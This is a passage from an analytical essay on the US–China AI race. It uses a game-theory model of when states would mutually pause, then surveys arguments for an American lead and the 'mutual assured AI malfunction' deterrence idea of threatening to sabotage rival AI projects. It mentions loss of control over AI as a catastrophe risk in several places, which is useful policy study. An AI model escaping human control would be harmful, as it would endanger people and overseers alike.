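A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability. For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If its rival pauses, a state has an expected payoff of 0.5 from pausing too and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, so pausing is better once C is above about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9.

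Between those two values, the states are in an assurance game, and each has to judge whether the other will pause. The same formulas give how sure each state must be that the other will pause before it does so itself. Defeat counts as 0 here, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

| Cost of losing control (C) | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
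|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |

Leaders who fear the technology more need less evidence about each other. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than losing to China would put C well above 1.6, so the condition for a stable mutual pause isn't demanding.

This result depends heavily on the values assumed for W and for the risk of catastrophe, however. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting W at 1, the value least favorable to an agreement. If W were 0.7, a mutual pause would need C to be only 0.8. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk themselves after looking at surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe; the New Indian Express wrongly calls it a survey median. If racing brought a 5 percent risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, C would have to be above 2.9.

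A gap between the two states makes the one behind less willing to agree to a pause. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause when C is above 0.4, but the laggard will join only when C is above 2.8. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time, the laggard's threshold rises to 3.9. A pause in this model only postpones the contest until the technology is safe, so a state that expects to lose gains little by waiting. Chip controls that lengthen the American lead would therefore make China less willing to pause, which is consistent with Beijing's complaint.

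The deciding factor is how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be, and Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. They point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Trump revoked the order in 2025, so officials' fears can also recede after an election. Roussel and colleagues' model treats each country as one person making one decision, which they list as one of its limitations. They also suspect that states would be more willing to pause if they didn't know who was ahead, but they haven't modeled this.

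### The case for keeping a lead

The same formulas also support the best argument for a long American lead. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both raced, and C is 2. The leader then does better by pausing, even if the laggard races. It still wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of losing control falls from 15 percent to about 3 percent, because control can then be lost only if the laggard wins.

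Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Kyle Chan sees a more immediate benefit in Trump's confidence that America is ahead, which he thinks makes it easier for Trump to approve talks with China at all.

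ChinaTalk argues that the American lead could survive an American slowdown because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. However, delaying releases would not slow research inside the companies. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

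Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for this to be enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, so the United States will probably need China's agreement. He and ChinaTalk could both be right about China, because a lead of several months is enough to make current models safer but far too short if the remaining problems take a decade to solve.

Rendall and colleagues object to racing for a lead. In an October 2026 paper, they warn that the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the resulting AI. They think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China neither attacking before America finishes nor holding out afterwards. It also depends on Washington choosing to spend its lead on safety, which Trump's refusal to slow AI development makes doubtful. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

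Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, but public conduct is weak evidence about a secretive government. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but one company's ambition doesn't establish what the Chinese state intends.

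Rendall and colleagues would start by sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Sharing methods of controlling AI would not require inspectors, and Rendall and colleagues think it could succeed even if every other measure failed. But sharing is difficult because some of these methods also make models more useful, and Trump has said he would rather not do it.

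### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that is falling behind could try to sabotage the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could itself restrain the race. In their view, if any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first by hacking or with the help of insiders and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his coauthors called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. It does not require a treaty, but rivals must be able to carry out the threat.

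Sabotage also requires governments to know a lot about a rival's project. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It must therefore find the project, judge how close it is to a decisive capability, and later find out whether the sabotage worked. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information than METR, and even METR could not agree with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research.

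Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to superintelligence. Its spies would raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if the rival were close, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. An alarm would then be right only about 30 percent of the time. The rival knows that few leaders would bomb a nuclear power on a warning like that.

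Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. A defender of the strategy can answer that sabotage only has to cause delay, and that the largest training sites are hard to hide. Even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious. Rendall and colleagues concede part of this, since they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it were clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

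A rival government that expected sabotage would spread its chips over smaller sites, keep copies of its models elsewhere and refuse inspectors who might reveal the locations. The threat of sabotage would therefore encourage secrecy, which would make the threat unreliable and the higher levels of Amodei's plan harder to verify.
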